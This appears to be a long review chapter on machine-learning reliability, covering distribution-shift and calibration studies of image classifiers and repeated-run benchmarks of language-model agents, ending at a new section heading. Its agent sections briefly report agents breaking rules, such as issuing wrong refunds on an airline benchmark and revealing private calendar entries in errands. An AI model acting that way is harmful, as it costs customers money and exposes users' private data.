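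Effective robustness, a model's height above the line, shows whether a training method does more than raise ordinary accuracy. In the tests on new CIFAR-10 photographs and later satellite images, fine-tuning a model pre-trained on ImageNet raised accuracy on both the original and the new images, but the model stayed on the same line, so its effective robustness was about zero. In the camera-trap test, pre-trained models followed a different line.

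### Where the line disappears

Camelyon17, the collection of breast cancer slides from the Stanford experiment, is the clearest exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at a new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Pre-training on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation either, though strong data augmentation reduced the variation.

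One possible cause is that many of the images are patches from the same slides, so the test set contains fewer independent cases than images. The team imitated this with CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few images. The scatter increased much more when they did this in the test set than in the training set. A test at one new hospital may have a similar problem, since all its images are made with that hospital's stains and equipment.

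Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, checked how common the line is. They took nine network designs pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on a range of image tasks, sometimes with only 10 or 100 examples per class. Their 36 datasets provided 172 pairs of familiar and shifted data, and they trained more than 31,000 networks.

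Accuracy on familiar and shifted data rose together in a clear line for only some pairs of datasets. For others, most networks scored close to 100% on familiar data but differed widely on shifted data, as in the underspecification experiments. On some pairs every network did badly on the shifted data, and on others the two accuracies showed no trend. The team never found a pair where accuracy on shifted data tended to fall as accuracy on familiar data rose, so they still recommended choosing the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data.

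Averaging over tasks hides these differences. The nine designs had average errors of 10.1% to 14.5% on familiar data and 36.4% to 44.3% on shifted data, and they ranked in the same order on both, apart from ties. Someone choosing a general-purpose design could rely on that ranking. But a hospital has only one pair of datasets, its vendor's and its own, and errors on those two may not be linearly related.

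### What else predicts accuracy after a shift

Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether other measures could predict accuracy under a shift. In-distribution accuracy was the best predictor they could compute from familiar data. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images and accuracy under adversarial attack also correlated with accuracy on the shifted data, but they added little to the prediction once in-distribution accuracy was accounted for.

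To make that adjustment, they fitted a line predicting shifted accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, then checked whether each measure correlated with the prediction errors. A measure can correlate strongly with shifted accuracy and still add nothing to in-distribution accuracy as a predictor. Suppose in-distribution accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with shifted accuracy and 0.9 with accuracy on corrupted images. If corrupted and shifted accuracy have a correlation of 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), corrupted accuracy has zero correlation with the prediction errors, so a tester who already knows the in-distribution accuracy gains nothing from the corrupted images.

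The 17 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, were therefore a poor substitute for real shifted data. Accuracy on other real shifted datasets was the best predictor, and it still added information after the adjustment. This suggests that a vendor with a limited budget should collect scans from several outside hospitals before building more elaborate tests from its own scans.

Calibration carried over from familiar to shifted data worse than any other measure. A network that was well calibrated on familiar data was not necessarily well calibrated on shifted data, and its calibration on familiar data did not predict its accuracy on shifted data either. Calibration on corrupted images better predicted calibration under a real shift, which was the one clear case where the corruptions were useful. Wenzel and colleagues point out that many systems in production are calibrated only on familiar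 data.

Adversarial robustness carried over best. Networks that resisted attacks on familiar images also tended to resist them on shifted images, but this robustness was only weakly related to accuracy on shifted images without an attack.

### When higher accuracy goes with worse results

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets where the models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. They warn that in such cases, researchers who select models by accuracy on familiar data will miss the models that do best on shifted data, and may never notice the pattern. Wenzel and colleagues saw no such reversals, perhaps partly because they used only four combinations of training settings, chosen to include the best performers.

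A misleading clue can cause such a reversal. If at the training hospitals the scanner mark from the earlier example is a better guide than the tissue, a model that relies more on the mark scores higher there and lower everywhere else.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data can also make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. They altered a collection of satellite images so that the region shown was a clue to the right answer, added label noise with a probability of 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that had memorised all the noisy labels, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data. The two rose together in networks trained without the noise and, less closely, in networks that saw the noisy labels but did not memorise them all.

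To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the right answer. Each such detail has little effect on familiar data, but a shift can change many of them at once. For a simple linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower limit on the chance that a shift turns a positive answer into a negative one:

chance of a changed answer ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n × (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

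Here n is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. The shift pushes these features against the classifier by γ on average, with a spread of σ. C is the highest score the classifier gives any case before the shift. If τ, M and σ are all 1, γ is 0.2 and C is 10, the limit is 39% for 100 irrelevant features and 99.8% for 400.

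In the simulations, more training data raised the classifier's accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. At a fixed rate of wrong labels, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, so the classifier used more irrelevant features.

These experiments show that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common. The label noise was far heavier than in ImageNet, where an estimated 6% of labels are wrong, and the misleading regional clue was also added on purpose. A developer can reduce the risk by checking labels and stopping training before the model fits all of them.

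### Calibration among strong and weak networks

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured the calibration of 117,702 small image networks, made by training each of 39,234 designs separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and a reduced version of ImageNet. For 6,466 of the designs, the team could also compare calibration with robustness to attacks and corruptions.

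Among the 1,000 most accurate of these designs on CIFAR-10, the more robust networks were also better calibrated. Among the top 4,000, most of the correlations disappeared, though robustness to one type of attack remained closely related to calibration. Accuracy and calibration improved together among networks with more than 90% accuracy, but showed no clear relationship across the full set.

The correlation between ECE and accuracy may be close to zero partly because networks at both ends of the accuracy range can be better calibrated than those in the middle. A network that guesses at random among ten classes with 10% confidence has an ECE of 0. A mediocre network with 70% accuracy and 85% average confidence can have an ECE of 0.15, and a strong one with 94% accuracy and 97% average confidence can have an ECE of 0.03.

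A very accurate network also has little room to be overconfident, so some of the correlation between accuracy and calibration among the best networks comes from how calibration error is calculated.

The calibration rankings were also unstable. A design's rank on CIFAR-10 was only weakly related to its rank on CIFAR-100, and among the top 1,000 designs it was negatively correlated with rank on the reduced ImageNet. Even on a single dataset, rankings before and after temperature scaling were almost unrelated. A buyer who plans to apply temperature scaling should therefore compare models after scaling, on data from the intended use.

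### 326 models and nine measures

In *Beyond Accuracy*, the broadest recent comparison, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on nine measures. They trained none of the models for the study, so the collection resembles what a developer might download. It includes convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining small neighbouring areas, and transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly.

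| Measure | How the team computed it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of ordinary test images classified correctly |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under two attacks, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on artificially degraded images, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Shift robustness | Accuracy on five sets of sketches, silhouettes and other unusual pictures, divided by ordinary accuracy |
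| Calibration error | Geometric mean of ECE and a variant with adaptive bins |
| Class balance | How even accuracy and confidence are across classes |
| Object focus | 1 minus the accuracy lost when an object gets a background from another class |
| Shape bias | How often the model follows shape when shape and texture conflict |
| Size | Number of adjustable values in the model |

They excluded out-of-distribution detection because the result depends on the detector as well as the model. They describe their tests as proxies and warn that other tests of the same properties might lead to different conclusions.

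Hesse and colleagues pooled all their models and found that most of the measures improved together. More accurate models tended to have better class balance, object focus, shape bias, shift robustness and adversarial robustness. Object focus was strongly correlated with every other measure except calibration error. The correlations in the Stanford table look very different, but they were calculated within training methods.

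Adversarial robustness had no statistically significant correlation with corruption robustness, shift robustness or calibration. Calibration error was the measure least connected to the others. In their discussion, Hesse and colleagues report that it was significantly correlated only with shift robustness, class balance and shape bias. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a significant correlation between higher accuracy and lower calibration error. These statements contradict each other, so the study leaves it unclear whether more accurate models are better calibrated.

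A statistically significant correlation can also be very weak. With 326 independent models, a correlation of only about 0.11 would be significant by the usual test, but it would account for about 1% of the variation. Many of the models are different sizes or versions of the same design, so they provide less evidence than 326 independent models would.

The correlations differed between groups of models. Among convolutional networks, models with higher adversarial robustness had lower corruption and shift robustness, while among transformers the three rose together. The negative relationship appeared only in convolutional networks trained on standard ImageNet, not in those trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. A correlation near zero across all 326 models can therefore hide opposite relationships within groups. For example, two groups of equal size with the same averages and spreads, but correlations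 of −0.5 and +0.5, have a combined correlation of 0.

When the team repeated the adversarial test with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, the average robustness score fell from 0.20 to 0.04. The two versions ranked the models fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.64, and the significant correlations with other measures stayed the same. But the top five models on a combined score of all nine measures changed completely. The new five were all adversarially trained and had accuracies of 73% to 77%, compared with 85% to 88% for the original five.

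### Earlier findings that depended on the models

Hesse and colleagues checked four earlier findings that their own results contradicted. They first repeated each comparison with models similar to those in the original work, then compared the result with the one from their larger collection of models.

| Earlier finding | With similar models | With the larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training improves calibration | ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09 | Calibration error rose slightly |
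| Longer training worsens calibration | ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.08 or 0.10 | Calibration error fell |
| More accurate models are worse calibrated | Not reproduced | More accurate models were better calibrated |
| Adversarial robustness goes with corruption and shift robustness | Correlations of 0.65 and 0.69 | No significant correlations |

They reproduced three of the four and concluded that the contradictions came from the small selections of models in earlier work. The fourth result in the table supports this well, because the same correlations disappeared when they added more models.

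The evidence from the first two is weaker. The repetitions used ECE alone, while the larger comparisons used the geometric mean of ECE and its variant, so the measure changed along with the models. The test of longer training also used recipes that differed from standard training in several ways besides length. In that test, the models trained for 600 rounds had a lower ECE (0.08) than those trained for 300 (0.10), the opposite of what we would expect from the earlier finding.

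The failure to reproduce the third finding, from Guo and colleagues, is weak evidence against it because the check used only two models, one with 78.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.05, the other with 77.1% and 0.06. The check also did not cover the other datasets in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

### Why the studies disagree

The range of accuracy among the models explains much of the disagreement. Suppose accuracy after a shift plotted against in-distribution accuracy follows a line with a slope of 1, and models typically lie one percentage point above or below it. If the models' in-distribution accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, R² is 0.996 (225/226). If the standard deviation is 1 point, R² is 0.5, although the line and the scatter around it are the same.

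Miller and colleagues deliberately included very weak models, which helps explain R² values above 0.99, whereas the underspecification experiments compared nearly equal models. Ordinary accuracy can distinguish good models from poor ones but still be useless for choosing between two good ones. Buyers usually have to choose between good models, because vendors seldom offer their poor ones.

In Tao and colleagues' results, calibration and robustness were more closely related among the best networks than in the wider set, probably because the relationship itself changes with accuracy. Narrowing the range of models therefore does not always weaken a correlation. A correlation found in a wide collection may not apply to its best models, or vice versa.

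The type of shift can change the sign of a correlation. Wenzel and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between calibration and accuracy on shifted data in one set of wildlife photographs, and a strong negative one in satellite images. A hospital cannot tell from their task averages which pattern its scans will follow.

Researchers also adjust for accuracy in different ways. Miller and colleagues compared raw accuracies, Hesse and colleagues divided by ordinary accuracy, and Wenzel and colleagues reported results with and without an adjustment. The adjusted figures show whether an extra test adds anything to ordinary accuracy, which helps in deciding which tests to run.

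### Does large-scale pre-training improve everything?

These disagreements would matter less if pre-training on large datasets improved every facet of reliability, because a buyer could then choose a model with extensive pre-training. *Plex* (Tran and colleagues, 2022) argues that large-scale pre-training can improve many facets at once. The newer comparison by Hesse and colleagues partly supports this claim. It matched models with standard training to similar models trained in other ways, and the table gives the average scores before and after each change.

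| Change | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Corruption robustness | Shift robustness | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, larger training set | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 |
| Transformers, larger training set | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
| Self-supervised pre-training, then fine-tuning | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
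| Vision-language training | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

In self-supervised pre-training, a model learns from images without labels. When the whole model was then fine-tuned, this pre-training improved every measure in the table except calibration, although the changes in calibration and corruption robustness could be due to chance. The gain in adversarial robustness disappeared under AutoAttack, where both groups scored 0.07. In the Stanford experiment, adversarial robustness was also the only measure that fine-tuned models did not improve on two of the three tasks.

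The fine-tuning method also affects the results. When developers kept the pre-trained model fixed and trained only its final layer, accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.75 and adversarial robustness from 0.20 to 0.10, while calibration improved.

Vision-language models learn to match images with text, and can classify pictures into categories described in words without training on labelled examples of those categories. On average, those in the comparison were as accurate on sketches and other unusual pictures as on ordinary photographs. They took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on the unusual pictures, and the best scored 87%, compared with 79% for the best other model. But they were less accurate on ordinary photographs than the matched standard models, and their average calibration error was more than seven times as high. A developer who chose one for its shift robustness would still need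 to check whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

These models may also explain some of the correlations across the full collection. They were unusually badly calibrated, and they scored unusually high on shift robustness, class balance and shape bias, the three measures that Hesse and colleagues list as significantly correlated with calibration error.

High scores on unusual pictures are harder to interpret when a model has learned from hundreds of millions of images, because it may have seen similar pictures before. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the datasets within standard benchmarks for unfamiliar data are not well separated from one another. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, also scores highly on these benchmarks without further training. Together, these results suggest that the benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the models'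 pre-training data overlap with the tests. Hesse and colleagues also think pre-training on similar pictures partly explains the high shift robustness of vision-language models. They doubt it is the whole explanation, because other models trained on similarly large datasets did worse. A hospital can avoid the problem by testing a model on its own unpublished scans, which the developer could not have used for training.

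## Repeated-run experiments on language models and agents

The classifier comparisons needed only one answer per image, but an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers ran the same tasks repeatedly to measure how often this happens. The results are relevant to a dispute about whether models become more reliable simply by becoming more capable. If they do, a buyer could look at accuracy alone.

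### Fifteen models from two years of releases

Rabanser and colleagues applied their twelve agent measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team ran each model as an agent on two benchmarks. The first was 165 of the 466 tasks in GAIA, which tests whether a general assistant can browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The second was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified answers, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds.

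Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the team reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats in the agent's environment. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a language model to check the record of its actions for rule violations.

The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at zero a model always picks the word it rates most probable. Some variation remains because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. If two words are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model picks. An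 agent that starts with a different word may then call a different tool.

### What improved and what did not

The overall reliability score rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of customer-service work makes consistent behaviour easier, but they do not rule out other causes, such as differences in difficulty.

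Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, including the newest. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order. The amount of computation they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, were generally more reliable, though their lead was smaller in reliability than in accuracy.

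Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. They differed far more in how well they handled reworded requests, which is surprising because rewording a request is a much milder disturbance than breaking a tool. Five rewordings per task give only a rough measure of this weakness. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes a larger design, with 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks and a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question. With that many wordings, a tester can separate the questions a model never answers correctly from those it answers correctly only with certain wordings.

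Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On tasks like GAIA's, a company could therefore trust a recent agent's average confidence more than before, but the agent's confidence in each answer would be little help in choosing which answers to check.

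Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, consistency usually rose or fell steadily, depending on the model. This was less expected, because outcomes should vary most on medium tasks if agents always solve the easy ones and always fail the hard ones. Costs became less predictable on harder tasks, where Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions. Calibration and discrimination worsened modestly as difficulty increased, while robustness had no systematic relationship with difficulty.

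### How well the lag holds up

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy rests on comparing two scales with different room for improvement. Outcome consistency makes up only one-ninth of the overall score, so raising it from 0.4 to a perfect 1 would add just 0.07 to that score. Robustness to faults and to changed surroundings makes up another two-ninths, and most models were already near the maximum on both. Users could therefore see a large improvement while the overall score barely rose.

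The formula for outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², adds to the problem because it gives reliable failure a high score. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64. If its success rate improves to 50%, its score falls to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. A flat trend could therefore hide a change from reliable failure to fairly reliable success. This would also explain why small models look consistent, without reference to how many solutions large models know.

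The Brier score has the opposite effect. If an agent always states 100% confidence, its predictability score equals its accuracy. If its accuracy then rose from 40% to 70%, its overall reliability score would rise by 0.10, even though its confidence would be as uninformative as before. The Brier score therefore cannot explain why reliability rose so little, and some of that small rise may only reflect higher accuracy.

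Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier preprint. The published paper still describes the measure in two different ways. According to an appendix, the measure adjusts for the largest variation possible at the agent's accuracy, which would remove much of accuracy's influence on the result. The formula in the main text instead divides by 0.25 regardless of accuracy.

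The temperature setting may also have put newer models at a disadvantage. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so the team left them on their default settings. Sampling may therefore have added variation to their runs but not to those of the other models, which the team ran at a temperature of zero. The team instead warns that a temperature of zero may overstate the consistency of agents whose users choose a higher setting to get better answers.

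Chance strongly affects the τ-bench results because there are only 26 tasks. If the consistency scores of individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 26 tasks has a standard error of 0.08, compared with 0.03 over the 165 GAIA tasks. Discrimination is even harder to measure, because an agent that solves 80% of the τ-bench tasks has only about five failures to compare with its successes. The improvement in discrimination on τ-bench is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of improvement on GAIA.

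Errors in the answer key affect the measures unequally. The team compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 verified ones. Accuracy was higher on the verified tasks, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent, but consistency was not reliably better. If the answer key is wrong, a good agent can fail all five runs, and the formula counts that as perfect consistency.

The team lists as limitations that they used one harness per benchmark and had not checked the language model that judged safety against human judgments. The fall in violations could partly reflect bias in the judge, though bias could explain the whole trend only if it affected old and new models differently.

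These objections weaken the finding that reliability lags more than the finding that agents remain inconsistent. Five runs per task overestimate consistency on average, so correcting for this would make agents look even less consistent. But the size of the lag depends on the weights in the reliability score, and a score based mainly on pass^k might have risen much faster.

### Everyday errands, three times each

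*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, reports pass^k directly. Agents attempted 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant, replying to a clinic or checking freight charges. Developers based the tasks on more than 10 million requests users had made to personal assistants. Each task comes with a folder of realistic files, typically almost 200, some outdated or contradictory.

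The team ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, running every task three times in each setting. One model did not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs. Ten tasks have automatic tests. For the other 90, a language model judges the result against a list of criteria for that task. Across those tasks, 340 criteria concern correctness and 381 concern safety. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

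GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, succeeding in 62.5% of single runs. In groups of three identical runs, it succeeded at least once in 75.1% of groups and all three times in 48.8%. If each run had an independent 62.5% chance of success, it would have succeeded at least once in 94.7% of groups and all three times in 24.4%. The three published rates imply that it succeeded exactly once in about 11.5% of groups and exactly twice in about 14.8%.

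| Successes in three runs | Expected with a 62.5% chance on every task | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| 1 | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| 0 | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Astra's failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which makes it more like the specialist in the earlier example than the generalist. The correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task is about 0.63. Trying again after a failure is unlikely to help much, since most of Astra's failures come from tasks that it failed all three times. But about a quarter of the groups had mixed results, so a single successful run does not prove that the agent can do the errand every time.

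The pattern varies between models, as the published averages show.

| Model | One run passes | All three runs pass | Runs that fail a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
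| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

After one success, the chance that two more runs succeed is 78% for Astra and 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (the second column of figures divided by the first). A success from a stronger model is therefore also better evidence that the model will succeed again.

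Across the 12 models, the correlation between the single-run pass rate and the rate of passing all three runs is 0.98. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, since passing all three runs requires passing each one. Even so, a buyer would rank these models in almost the same order using either rate.

The ranking is less helpful for choosing between models with similar accuracy. In the OpenClaw harness, Muse Wonder Full passed 48.7% of single runs and passed all three runs in 24.3% of groups, while Claude Opus 5.5 had rates of 49.3% and 32.3%. I picked this pair for its large difference, which is probably larger than a typical buyer would find. Among the leaders, Astra in the Codex harness and Sol in the Hermes harness both passed 64.7% of single runs, but they passed all three runs in 54.7% and 50.0% of groups.

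The five harnesses had similar average pass rates, from 42.9% to 45.2%, though one model scored 9 points below its own average in one of them.

### Effects of strict grading

Some ShellBench runs fail only because the agent does not cite a file. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files it used to settle the budget and timing. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. In 331 attempts, the agent failed solely because it did not name the required files, and it got the same grade as if it had sent the group to a closed restaurant.

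When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated information, Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7% and GPT-6 Luna's from 18.8% to 38.4%. The pass rates therefore depend heavily on what counts as success, although the order of the models hardly changed.

Strict criteria can also concentrate failures in particular tasks. In eight of nine attempts at the restaurant task in Codex, and one of nine in OpenClaw, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because it didn't name its sources. An agent that habitually leaves out its sources will fail such a task every time, however well it chooses restaurants. Some of Astra's consistent failures may be of this kind, and a clearer request might fix them.

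The judge, however, makes the agent look less consistent than it is. In a separate check, the judge gave 6 of 40 unchanged submissions both a pass and a fail when it graded them repeatedly. If the judge wrongly failed 5% of correct runs at random, an agent that did everything right would pass 95% of single runs but would pass all three runs in only 86% of groups of three.

The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the three leading models. Human annotators agreed with it on 89.9% of 278 sampled decisions about individual criteria, but nobody checked its verdicts on whole tasks. Koc and colleagues mention combining judges from several model families instead. That would help show whether Sol scores its own outputs too highly, which matters because the three leaders are only 1.1 points apart.

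### Correct work that fails on safety

The agent met every correctness criterion in 26,151 runs, but 9.9% of those runs failed a safety criterion. One example of such a failure is a reply that proposes a suitable appointment to a clinic but reveals a private calendar entry. About 21% of the remaining runs failed a safety criterion, so correct runs were safer on average.

More accurate models also tended to fail fewer safety criteria. The correlation across the 12 models is about −0.71, much weaker than the correlation between single and repeated success. Gemini 4 Carbon is the main exception, with the fourth-highest pass rate but a safety failure in 20.6% of runs. In two of the harnesses, more than 13% of its runs left no files and so failed every criterion. Excluding runs that left no files, its safety failure rate is 15.8%, still well above the rates of the other leading models.

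GPT-6 Luna, the least accurate model, failed a safety criterion in 7.9% of its correct runs, compared with 13.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. This does not show that Luna is safer, because a weak model probably gets only the easier tasks right, and those may offer fewer chances to do harm.

Some safety failures are also just incomplete answers. The most-failed safety criterion among the tasks meant for public release requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that never mentions the pickup fails it. Koc and colleagues judge that an omission is enough to fail six of the ten most-failed criteria in that set. The judge may also have been too strict, since annotators confirmed 81 of the 84 safety passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 safety failures. Because some criteria under both headings measure completeness, accuracy and safety may be less closely related than the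 correlation suggests.

### Simple questions that models sometimes miss

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can answer simple questions every time. Their benchmark, which Google DeepMind and other Google teams developed, has 544 prompts that most people could answer. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions of one task.

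The team tested 18 models, including some of Google's own. The five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. On family pass@4, which gives credit if any of the repeated attempts solves the task, all five scored 100%. On family pass^4, which requires success across the repeated runs and the related versions, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

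A wide gap arises partly because it compares a very lenient score with a very strict one. Four versions with four runs each make 16 answers per family. If family pass^4 requires all 16 to be right, a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would score only 61%, and its gap would be about 39 points. The best models had smaller gaps, of 7.6 to 19.5 points, so their errors seem to cluster in particular prompts, as Astra's do in particular errands.

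The lenient score also hardly varies. In a set of 12 representative models, it ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The gap between the two is therefore almost equal to 100% minus the strict score. Someone choosing among these models would learn far more from whether a model solves a simple task every time than from whether it can solve it once.

Questions about images produced 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less on these than on text and symbols. A text-only service would never handle image questions, so its buyer would need the score for text prompts alone.

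### The claim of progress in six months

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" on the benchmark over the last six months but gives no figures. This seems to contradict the claim that reliability lags, though how the team chose the prompts makes some apparent progress likely even if models had not improved.

In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tried candidate prompts on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a prompt only if at least one model made at least one error in four attempts. This removed any prompt that all five models answered correctly every time, even if a later model would get it wrong.

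Suppose, as an extreme case, that two models each always fail 5% of a large collection of simple prompts, and that their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the older model fails, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 95%, although they are equally reliable on the full collection. The actual filter was much milder because it used five models and required only one error, and each family also includes related versions of the original prompt. But it still favours later models over the ones used to choose the prompts.

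Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. If those questions enter the benchmark, today's models will be at the same disadvantage in comparisons with next year's. A fairer measure of progress would use prompts chosen without looking at any model's errors.

The Princeton experiment avoids this particular problem because Rabanser and colleagues did not choose the GAIA and τ-bench tasks by which of their 15 models failed them. Their data also cover two years instead of six months. But their newest models date from mid-2026, so their results do not rule out a large improvement since then. The two claims also concern different kinds of tasks. A model can become much better at answering simple questions correctly every time while remaining inconsistent on long tasks, where an early mistake can ruin the later steps.

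### Does capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that most of this testing is unnecessary because developers need only make models more capable, and reliability will follow. A model with 100% accuracy succeeds every time, so it is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence. A similar argument applies to fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors has the same error rate for every group of people.

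They accept the argument for a perfect model but consider it irrelevant to current models, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect models to keep falling short because researchers write harder benchmarks as models improve. When accuracy is below 100%, it cannot by itself distinguish a specialist from a generalist. A model can also do well on a benchmark but much worse when users phrase requests differently.

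The range of pass^k values possible at a given average accuracy depends on k, the number of runs of a task in which the system must succeed. If those runs are independent, pass^k is lowest when the system has the same chance of success on every task and highest when it either always succeeds or always fails on each task.

| Accuracy on one run | Possible range of pass^3 | Possible range of pass^100 |
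|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 24.4% to 62.5% | about 0% to 62.5% |
| 90% | 72.9% to 90% | about 0% to 90% |
| 99% | 97.0% to 99% | 36.6% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% to 99.9% | 90.5% to 99.9% |

Astra's accuracy of 62.5% was consistent with a pass^3 anywhere from 24.4% to 62.5%, and repeated runs were needed to show that it was 48.8%. At 99% accuracy, three runs would add little. However, an airline agent with 99% accuracy that handles the same kind of request 100 times a day would still need a repeated test, because its chance of a day without errors could be anywhere from about 37% to 99%.

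The objection is strongest for measures that include accuracy. ShellBench's most accurate models were also the most likely to succeed three times out of three, and the best models on Humanity's First Exam did well on both single and repeated attempts. The objection is weaker for discrimination, which on GAIA did not improve as models became more accurate. The evidence is unclear for outcome consistency, because its formula gives a high score to a model that always fails.

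Whether the average score is enough on its own also depends on the tasks. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) compares eight models over three runs per task. On its particle-physics tasks, six of the eight had similar averages, between 0.63 and 0.71, when only each model's best run was counted. The models' ordinary averages differed mainly because some failed more often. A buyer who saw only those averages might conclude that the lower-scoring models could not do the work, when most could on some attempts. Counting only the best of three runs favors models whose results vary a lot, so the models' abilities may differ more than these figures suggest.

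How much the remaining inconsistency matters depends on whether someone reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because programmers review the code. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful in that role. If it issues refunds without review, each failure reaches a customer, and a higher average success rate is a poor substitute for knowing which requests it will get wrong.

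## Trials that compare test scores with results among users

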